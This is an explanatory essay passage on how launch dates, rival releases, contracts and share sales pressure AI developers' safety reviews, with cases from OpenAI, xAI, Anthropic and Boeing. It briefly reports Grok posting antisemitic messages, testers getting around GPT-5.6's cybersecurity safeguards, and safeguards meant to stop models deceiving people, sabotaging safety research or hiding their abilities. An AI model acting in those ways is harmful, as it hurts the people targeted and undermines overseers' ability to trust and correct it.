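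More plaintiffs have since made similar claims. In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation, Complaint*, filed in June 2026, Kristie Carrier alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" because he feared that OpenAI was falling behind its competitors. The complaint also quotes the remark about the party. These repeated claims don't necessarily come from additional witnesses, because several complaints can draw on the same newspaper article. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states also accuse the company of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing.

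### What the courts have decided

The rulings so far have been about how the cases should proceed. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related case about a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That decision does not settle any questions about the launch of GPT-4o.

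By 1 December 2026, the coordinated group before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described families who were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

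The court may never need to decide why OpenAI chose 13 May. One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which depends mainly on whether the design was defective rather than on how careful the maker was. The reasons for the date matter more to the negligence claims, which depend on what a careful company would have done. A settlement could leave both questions unanswered. But if the cases go ahead, OpenAI may have to produce calendars and messages from April and May 2024, which would be much better evidence about the date than anything now public.

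### Grok 4, July 2025

Elon Musk had announced that his AI company, xAI, would present a new model, Grok 4, in a livestream on the evening of 9 July 2025. On 8 July, the company's existing Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and restricted the bot, then held the livestream as planned and released Grok 4.

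On 12 July, xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot on X. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If that explanation is right, the posts were weak evidence against Grok 4 itself but stronger evidence about xAI's checks on changes to its products, which would also apply to the new model.

Anyone reviewing Grok 4 on Wednesday had about a day to work out whether the failure behind the offensive posts could also affect it, and xAI did not publish its explanation until three days after the launch. A review body that required proof of safety would probably have waited for the cause, while one that required proof of danger could have let the launch go ahead because the posts came from a different system. The launch shows how little time a fixed date can leave for review, but it does not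 show that the date defeated a veto, since there is no public evidence that anyone at xAI asked for a delay.

### What a missed date costs

The $80 million in the worked example was invented. The best-known attempt to measure the cost of lateness is *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997), which studied 101 announcements by listed companies that a new product would be late. It used an event study, which compares a company's share price movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the wider market. The difference estimates how investors reacted to the news.

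Hendricks and Singhal found that companies announcing product delays lost an average of 5.25% of their market value. A company can announce a delay only if people were expecting the product, so they were measuring reactions to missed expectations. This makes their figure closer to *C* than a general estimate of what slow development costs. In a 2008 follow-up covering more than 450 companies, they found that product delays also reduced profitability. That result is consistent with the share-price finding but does not replicate it, because the follow-up used accounting results.

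According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion. A 5.25% fall from the lower figure would be about $4.5 billion, more than 50 times the commitments in the worked example. If a reviewer entered that loss as *C* against a possible harm of $2 billion, the break-even probability would exceed 200%, so no evidence of danger could justify a delay.

There are good reasons not to do this. A fall in share price combines the cost of the delay with the effect of whatever else investors learn from the announcement. If a company postpones a product because it doesn't work, the shares fall partly because investors learn of the fault, which launching on time would not have fixed. Only the loss caused by the delay itself belongs in *C*. The 5.25% is also an average of percentages, in which a small company with one important product counts as much as a large one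 with hundreds. The same delay would probably reduce Google's value by a much smaller percentage than a start-up's.

Private companies have no daily share price, so investors' reactions to a delay appear later and less clearly, when the company raises money or employees sell shares. By then, the delayed model may have come out and done well. A private developer can still lose customers, staff and funding because of a delay, but Hendricks and Singhal's average isn't a reliable way to estimate how much.

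Evidence from event studies of product delays applies less directly to delays for safety reasons. Investors might take a safety delay as a warning that the model has a serious fault, as a sign that the company's controls work, or even as evidence that a model dangerous enough to hold back must be unusually capable. A harmful release can also reduce a company's value, so a delay that prevents one may save shareholders money that an event study of the delay would not measure. OpenAI held back GPT-4o's voice feature for more safety tests after showing it to the public, but the company was private, so there was no share price from which to measure investors' reaction.

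## Deadlines set by rivals

A company can cancel an event it has booked or retract a date it has announced, but it can't control when a competitor launches. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the company may lose customers with each week of extra testing, even if it has announced no launch date and signed no partners.

In the earlier formula, a rival raises *B*, the value of releasing now instead of waiting, whereas commitments raise *C*. The developer in the worked example valued an immediate release at $40 million. Suppose a rival will launch next week, and launching second would permanently cost the developer another $20 million in sales. Stopping the release would then cost $60 million before any commitments, and the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 3%. With the $80 million of commitments, it would rise from 6% to 7%.

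Once the rival has launched, the developer has lost the $20 million whatever the reviewers decide. The loss is then a sunk cost, so the break-even probability returns to 2% or 6%. The pressure on reviewers is therefore greatest just before the rival's launch, when the developer may have heard only a rumour of it. The pressure can continue after the launch if customers keep leaving every week until the developer has a competing model.

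### A two-firm example

These figures are also invented. Two firms have equally good models. Each needs four weeks to test its model properly, but can launch after one, two, three or four. The market is worth $100 million. If both launch in the same week, they get $50 million each. Otherwise, the first gets $70 million and the second gets $30 million. Each week of testing that a firm skips adds $25 million of expected harm, of which the firm pays $5 million and other people bear $20 million.

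If both firms test for four weeks, each earns $50 million. But a firm that expects its rival to take four weeks can launch after three and earn $65 million, which is $70 million in sales minus $5 million for the skipped week. The rival can work this out too and plan to launch after two weeks.

| Rival tests for | Earnings from launching in the same week | Earnings from launching a week earlier | Earnings from testing for four weeks |
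|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | $50 million | $65 million | $50 million |
| Three weeks | $45 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| Two weeks | $40 million | $55 million | $30 million |
| One week | $35 million | not possible | $30 million |

Each firm earns the most by launching a week before its rival, until there is no week left to cut. Both therefore launch after one week of testing. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan. The firms still split the market equally, but each earns $15 million less than if both had tested for four weeks, and other people bear an extra $120 million of expected harm.

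The race depends on how much customers reward the first firm to launch. If launching first brought in $52 million instead of $70 million, skipping a week of testing would cost a firm more than it gained, and both firms would finish their tests. They would also finish if they had to pay for all of the harm, because skipping a week would then cost a firm $25 million to gain $20 million.

A firm can also refuse to race. If a rival launches after one week, testing for four weeks costs the firm only $5 million in earnings and spares other people $60 million of expected harm. A review body would insist on the tests even if it gave other people's losses only a tenth of the weight of the firm's own. However, the example assumes the harm from each model doesn't depend on how many people use it. If customers who leave the careful firm make the rival's less-tested model more dangerous, the added harm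 offsets some of the benefit of testing.

### Races between AI developers

The first well-known race of this kind was in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine Bing the next day. A Google advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on 8 February Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value. Bing's chatbot insulted some users and declared its love to one, so Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. That April, Bloomberg reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. She replied that the decision had not been hers alone.

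In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate new models such as o3, whereas GPT-4 had been tested for six months, starting before ChatGPT set off the race. People involved said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said a tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

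OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But two of the complaints were not about speed. One was about OpenAI's promise to test for misuse with fine-tuned models, which have had further training on selected data to bring out dangerous abilities. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

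Testers had also worked on checkpoints, intermediate versions that engineers were still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder. A company that tests a checkpoint also needs evidence that later changes made no difference. Checkpoint testing saves time because it can start before the model is finished, so it appeals to companies racing to release their models.

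The claim that rivals caused the shorter tests rests on unnamed sources. Neither The Decoder nor City AM describes a reviewer who asked OpenAI for a delay and didn't get one.

After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, postponing other projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Press reports said that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model rather than to run more safety tests.

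OpenAI denied that it had rushed GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Early-access customers, including Notion, Shopify and Zoom, had been using the model for several weeks, which suggests that OpenAI had a working version before the code red. These trials are good evidence that OpenAI did not build the model in a hurry, but they mainly tested performance and don't establish how long the safety review took, or whether it finished before customers began to rely on the model.

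On launch day, Altman said that Gemini 3 had "less of an impact on our metrics than we feared", The Standard reported. Altman had a commercial reason to play down a competitor. But if the remark was accurate, a reviewer who had used the company's earlier fears to estimate *B* would have overestimated how much the company would lose by waiting.

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 within minutes of OpenAI releasing a competing model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which was designed for programming. At least one company may have known or guessed the other's timing, but the close launches alone do not prove it.

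GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. It passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the classification as a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model had the dangerous capability.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If the allegation is right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, a California law that has required large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks since January 2026.

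OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

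The Safety Advisory Group agreed, so this is a poor example of a company overruling its reviewers. The timing of the clarification is more concerning. OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the safety report it published with the model, ten months after adopting the framework. If it had settled on a stricter reading earlier, engineers would have had time to build the safeguards. On launch day, the same reading would have meant holding back a finished model while Anthropic's went on sale. There is no public evidence that this affected OpenAI's interpretation, but a company can avoid the suspicion by settling unclear rules before it knows which reading would delay a launch.

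### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements in that area would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

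The argument for this clause is about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. Suppose OpenAI's model alone would create a 4% chance of a disaster. If an equally capable rival model is already available without safeguards, an attacker who cannot use OpenAI's model can use that one. Releasing OpenAI's model might then raise the total risk only from 4% to 4.5%. A reviewer with a break-even probability of 2% would stop the release if there were no rival model, but would approve it when the rival is available because it adds only 0.5 percentage points of risk.

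Such clauses let the least careful developer lower everyone else's standards. If one company releases a dangerous model with few safeguards, every competitor with such a clause can reduce its own safeguards to just above that level. Each company may calculate that its release adds only a little risk, but several releases together can add much more. A second unprotected model also gives attackers another option if the first company later fixes or withdraws its model.

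The clause's conditions limit its use in a race. The rival must already have developed or released the system, so a rumour of a launch isn't enough, and confirming that the rival's safeguards are weaker takes time. This makes the clause more useful to a company catching up than to one trying to launch first. Fortune (2025) noted that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals' releases earlier in the review, with fewer conditions, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. It takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The framework does not require a public announcement at this step. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model is already out, without OpenAI formally changing its requirements.

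Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite the framework, which may change these terms. On 1 September, OpenAI still referred readers to the April 2025 version, so the rival-release clause apparently still applied.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Many readers understood the pause as a firm commitment, although the company had kept the right to revise its policy, including in response to less careful competitors.

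On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with one that depends partly on what other developers do. The new policy separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Its main argument is that the world could become less safe if one company paused while others carried on, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

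Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with competition. Its tests could not always establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models had arrived. Government action had been slow, and a single company probably couldn't implement some of the safeguards for the highest levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

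By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) committed the company to delaying "highly capable" models in two situations. These are roughly models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for their models, it will delay its own until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

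Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a rival's deadline matters most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to. A reviewer who wanted to stop a release in such a race could no longer cite an unconditional rule and would have to argue that this particular delay was worth falling behind competitors.

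Whether that makes the policy worse depends on what the customers would do. A delay by Anthropic might do little to reduce total risk if they would move to a more dangerous model, as the company argues, but it could still prevent considerable harm if many would wait or keep using an older model, as in the two-firm example. Anthropic's argument also seems stronger for a long pause, in which it might lose its place among the leading developers, than for two more weeks of testing. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

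A conditional commitment can still help if competitors make similar ones and can check that the others are complying. Two firms that would both rather test for four weeks than race can each promise to wait as long as the other does. But each needs evidence before launch that the other is waiting, and AI companies keep many of their plans and test results secret.

### Government requests to hold back

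A government can delay several companies at once, so a careful developer need not fall behind its rivals by delaying alone. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns that they could carry out cyberattacks. The restrictions kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

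The government then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff only a short list of trusted partners would get the model at first, with the government "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request came out of conversations with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

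OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the government. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the model's cybersecurity safeguards "within hours" during testing before deployment, and that OpenAI said it fixed these weaknesses before the public release. A short delay can make such repairs possible, though it isn't clear that OpenAI would have launched without the fixes if the government had not intervened.

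Staggering a release changes the deadline that rivals set for the company that has to wait. While the government restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI could compete for Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic could do the same when OpenAI was restricted. Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, launched new models in the same week as GPT-5.6's public release. Those models were somewhat less capable, so a government concerned about the most dangerous abilities had some reason to treat them differently. But customers who needed only a good programming model could choose one of them instead.

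The preview limited misuse and kept some revenue coming in. But like any early access, it could also make a later refusal harder, even though the government approved each partner individually.

A federal review that every US developer had to pass would work better if it required the same testing from all of them. In the two-firm example, requiring four weeks of testing before launch would leave each firm with $50 million and remove the extra harm. Neither firm could gain by cutting its tests short. Both would still have a reason to submit their models early, and a review that began with an unfinished model might have to start again when the model changed. But racing to submit is still better than racing to launch, because the public does not yet have access to the model.

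American companies would still face a deadline set by developers outside the United States. The Center for AI Safety reports that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, came closer to the leading American models without generally matching them. American companies could argue that each week of federal review helps such competitors catch up.

Political support for a compulsory review was uncertain. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for the most advanced AI in July, and Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements in September. President Trump rejected calls for regulation that month, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Without a general rule, the government could still ask individual companies to wait, but a company would not know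 in advance whether its rivals would have to wait too.

### A joint slowdown and antitrust law

Competitors could also agree to slow down. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

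Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support the same day. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said the shift towards safety would have a downside but would be worth it.

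Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would give subscribers less for their money. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. The plaintiffs' case relies mainly on the public statements of support, but these do not necessarily amount to an agreement, and the suit alone does not establish that the companies changed any launch.

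The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to companies that, in the complaint's words, "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". In the two-firm example, the firms would race if each had to decide separately. An agreement to test for four weeks would delay customers' access by three weeks and prevent $120 million of expected harm to other people. But the plaintiffs reasonably worry that competitors allowed to agree on safety delays could also use them to avoid competing on price or quality.

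Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies could start work without waiting for an antitrust exemption or new laws. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) opposed an exemption and called the request "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A slowdown can preserve the leader's advantage, so the leader may have commercial as well as safety reasons to propose one.

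A waiver would make it legally safer for companies to discuss a slowdown, but it would not make them stick to an agreement. If both firms in the example promise four weeks of testing, either can break the promise, launch after three and gain $15 million. The other firm will notice only after it has lost first place. It can respond by racing in future, which would cost the cheating firm $15 million at every later launch. Firms that expect to compete many times therefore have a reason to keep the agreement. A firm that is short of money, or thinks the next model will decide the market, may not have that reason.

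An agreement would also need a way to tell when a company had reached a limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is easier to compare than a general impression of capability, but a model that predicts text well is not necessarily dangerous, and training for a particular task can make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity much.

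On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Such limits could reduce the pressure to build more powerful models before the safeguards are ready, but two companies with models below the limit could still compete to launch first. To remove that pressure, they would also have to agree on how much testing to complete before release and let someone check that it was done.

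## Customer contracts, launch partners and advertising

A rival's launch can make a delay harmful even for a developer that has made no promises. Contracts, partnerships and advertisements are promises, and the consequences of breaking one depend on who relied on it and how they can respond.

If a launch is delayed, a customer whose contract has a penalty clause can charge the developer, while a partner without one can only complain or choose another supplier next time. Some bills are due whether or not the model is released, so the reviewer should treat them like sunk costs.

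| Commitment | Who relies on it | What stopping the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sales contract with a penalty | The customer | The payment set in the contract |
| Early access without a penalty | Companies building on the model | Lost trust, perhaps lost future business |
| Same-day launch on a cloud platform | The platform and its customers | Repeated work, lost trust and any fee in the contract |
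| Computing contract | The supplier | Nothing, unless the developer then can't pay |
| Advertising | People who buy because of it | Refunds or damages, but not the cost of past advertisements |

### Boeing's agreement with Southwest

The clearest example of a contract that put a price on a safety decision is from aviation. In 2011, Boeing was developing the 737 MAX to succeed its 737 Next Generation, or NG. Airlines that flew the NG wanted to move their pilots to the new aircraft with as little training as possible. A computer-based course takes a few hours, but simulator training requires expensive machines that some airlines did not have.

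That December, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably "due to any reason", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, would decide how much training pilots needed. If the FAA required more than ten hours or any simulator time, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond ten hours.

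In a passage quoted by AirInsight, the committee describes the rebate differently, as a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Under the first version, it is unclear whether Boeing would owe the rebate if pilots needed one simulator session and could then fly both models.

If the ruling did trigger the rebate, it would cost Boeing $1 million for each aircraft delivered to Southwest, on top of the training payments. Those payments would grow with each extra hour of training, but the rebate would come due all at once, much like the losses from missing a public launch date.

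Under the contract, a strict ruling on training would have cost Boeing money, but not the FAA. Boeing had designed the aircraft and held test results that the FAA did not have. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority over training, but its real authority depended partly on what Boeing told it.

The clause made sense for Southwest, which would have to train thousands of pilots if the new aircraft differed too much from the old one, because only Boeing could control how much it differed. Familiar controls can also make an aircraft safer. But "any reason" included safety reasons, so Boeing could owe as much for a difference that protected passengers as for a careless one.

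### What the contract explains about the 737 MAX

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, cite the contract as an example of Boeing's "tremendous financial incentives" to avoid simulator training. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told them that avoiding it was a "design objective". In July 2014, more than two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced that MAX pilots would not need simulator training.

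In February 2015, Boeing's chief technical pilot warned colleagues that requiring simulator training would be "unrecoverable" for some customers because they had no simulators. That year, FAA staff thought several of the aircraft's systems would require simulator training. The FAA eventually required none, and it estimated that pilots could complete the approved computer course in about two hours.

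The committee found that the goal also discouraged Boeing from adding some safety features to the aircraft, including a synthetic airspeed indicator, which estimates speed from other data as a check on the usual sensors. Such a feature might have led the FAA to require simulator training. When a developer leaves out a safeguard to avoid an unfavourable ruling, the reviewer may never get to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks.

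Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down without a command from the pilot. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when it activated, and "found this catastrophic". Boeing did not give the FAA this result. MCAS played a key role in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In January 2020, with the MAX grounded, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

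In its findings on pilot training, the committee attributes these choices to Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training, but doesn't trace any of them to the Southwest contract. Boeing had other reasons for this goal besides that contract. It promised easy training to sell the MAX to other airlines, and it was under financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, as the committee noted in a summary reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. After certification, the chief technical pilot persuaded another airline to drop its plans for simulator training, and later boasted that such efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

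Boeing would probably have resisted simulator training even without the rebate. A stricter ruling in 2015 might not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS was not among the systems that FAA staff thought needed simulator training. The contract shows that Boeing would lose a known sum if one safety decision went against it, but not that anyone at the company hid a test result or left out a safeguard to avoid that loss.

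### Companies that build on an unreleased model

AI developers announce which companies tried a model early, but the announcements seldom include what the two sides promised each other. No counterpart to the Southwest rebate appears in the public accounts of the launches described here, though confidential contracts could contain one.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, published when the model launched in December 2025, said that Notion, Box, Shopify, Harvey and Zoom had tried the model and found it state of the art at long tasks and at using other software. Harvey makes AI tools for lawyers, and Box manages companies' files. Fortune reported that OpenAI called such testers "Alpha customers".

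Box had a product ready on the day GPT-5.2 launched. *How OpenAI's GPT-5.2 delivers lightning-fast, specialist-level reasoning* told all of Box's AI customers they could use the model "today" and encouraged them to try it on their hardest documents. It gave the example of a medical team combining safety evidence from dozens of research papers.

If OpenAI's reviewers had stopped GPT-5.2 the day before launch, Box would have had to withdraw its announcement and leave its customers with an older model. That would have been embarrassing and wasted some preparation, but the older product would presumably have kept working. OpenAI would also have had to contact the other companies and rewrite its own announcement. These losses would have been mostly reputational, unless the companies' contracts made OpenAI pay for the delay.

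The losses can be larger for a company that redesigns its product around the new model. VKTR reported that some of GPT-5.2's early partners said the model had changed their software architecture. A company that only swaps one model for another can probably switch back quickly, but if it has also removed parts of its software because the new model can do their work, it has to restore them.

Suppose a partner has spent $300,000 adapting its software, and restoring the old version would cost $50,000. The $300,000 is gone whether or not the reviewers cancel the model, so only the $50,000 and the profit the partner expected from the new product count against a veto. With 20 such partners, restoring the old versions would cost $1 million. If the reviewers want only two more weeks, the partners may be able to keep the old versions running and use the new work later.

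Early access can therefore become a stronger commitment without anyone signing a new contract. In the first week, a partner is still trying out the model and can easily give it up. A few weeks later, it may have trained its staff and told its own customers what to expect. A review body that counts the partners only when access begins will underestimate how disruptive a later refusal would be.

Early access can also reveal faults that the developer's own tests missed, because partners try the model on real work. But a partner that plans to launch its own product on the same day has some reason to play down a fault that could delay both launches.

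### Cloud platforms

Developers often sell new models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft from the first day. The platform has to set aside machines, publish prices and write instructions, and it may promote the model at its own events. If the reviewers refuse clearance just before launch, the developer has to stop the release on every platform. Some of the customers waiting for the model may deal only with the platform.

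A platform that supplies much of an AI company's funding and computing power could respond to a missed launch by offering worse terms in the next negotiation, even if the contract has no penalty clause. OpenAI, for example, warned prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. There is no public evidence that Microsoft has threatened OpenAI with worse terms over a safety delay.

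The partner may also want the delay. A cloud company doesn't want to sell a model that attacks its customers' systems, and it can usually offer them another model while they wait. A partner on a joint review body, like the Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft once shared with OpenAI, is both a reviewer and a customer that could lose if the body refuses to approve a launch.

### What Anthropic told investors

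A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must publish a prospectus that describes, among other things, its risks. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages covered risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic told investors about some risks that bear directly on a safety veto. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company said its success depended largely on having the best models, and that their abilities might advance faster than it could develop and test safety measures. Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company's directors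 must weigh its public-benefit purpose alongside shareholders' interests, even where the two conflict.

Warning investors in advance probably makes a delay easier to defend. Shareholders who read the prospectus before buying may still be angry about a postponed model, but they can't easily complain that Anthropic hid the possibility.

The prospectus also describes a safety delay in which Anthropic put off training a new model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft of the model's weights. Training can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, so delaying it costs money. But at that stage the company has no finished model to sell, and it is less likely to have partners who have already built products on one.

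Mills mentions minimum payments that Anthropic owes to computing suppliers, but no promised delivery date for a model and no penalty owed to customers if one is late. Mills's short summary of a long document could easily have left out such a term, and some customers may have enough bargaining power to get one. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections, though these need not concern release dates.

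Nolan also describes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A developer can therefore know what it would owe a customer for a late model but have no insurer's price for the catastrophe that the delay might prevent. Reviewers may give more weight to the amount owed simply because it is easier to find.

### A share sale as a deadline

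A share sale can create pressure to release a model. In September 2026, three sources said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its listing to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). A popular new model could increase what investors would pay for the shares, but only if it is released before the sale. The sources described a plan under discussion, and their account does not establish that Anthropic shortened any tests.

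Companies can also move the date of a stock market listing. Anthropic was considering a delay until after the US midterm elections, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI put off its listing until 2027. Its managers preferred to wait for a $1 trillion valuation rather than accept less in 2026, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026). PitchBook found nothing that forced OpenAI to sell shares sooner, but noted that private investors would have to fund another year of losses.

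Managers of a listed company may fear that any delay will reduce the share price, as product delays did on average in Hendricks and Singhal's study. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic nevertheless announced a six-week delay to its next model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

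*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on news of the pause. This one case doesn't show why investors reacted that way, or whether they would react the same way to a second delay. But it is enough to reject the idea that a listed AI company will always lose market value by delaying a release.

The six-week delay also complicates a reading of the prospectus published a month earlier. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic would not slow the pace of AI development by itself, and that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The delay is short and doesn't slow the whole field, but Anthropic made this sacrifice without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

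### Computing commitments

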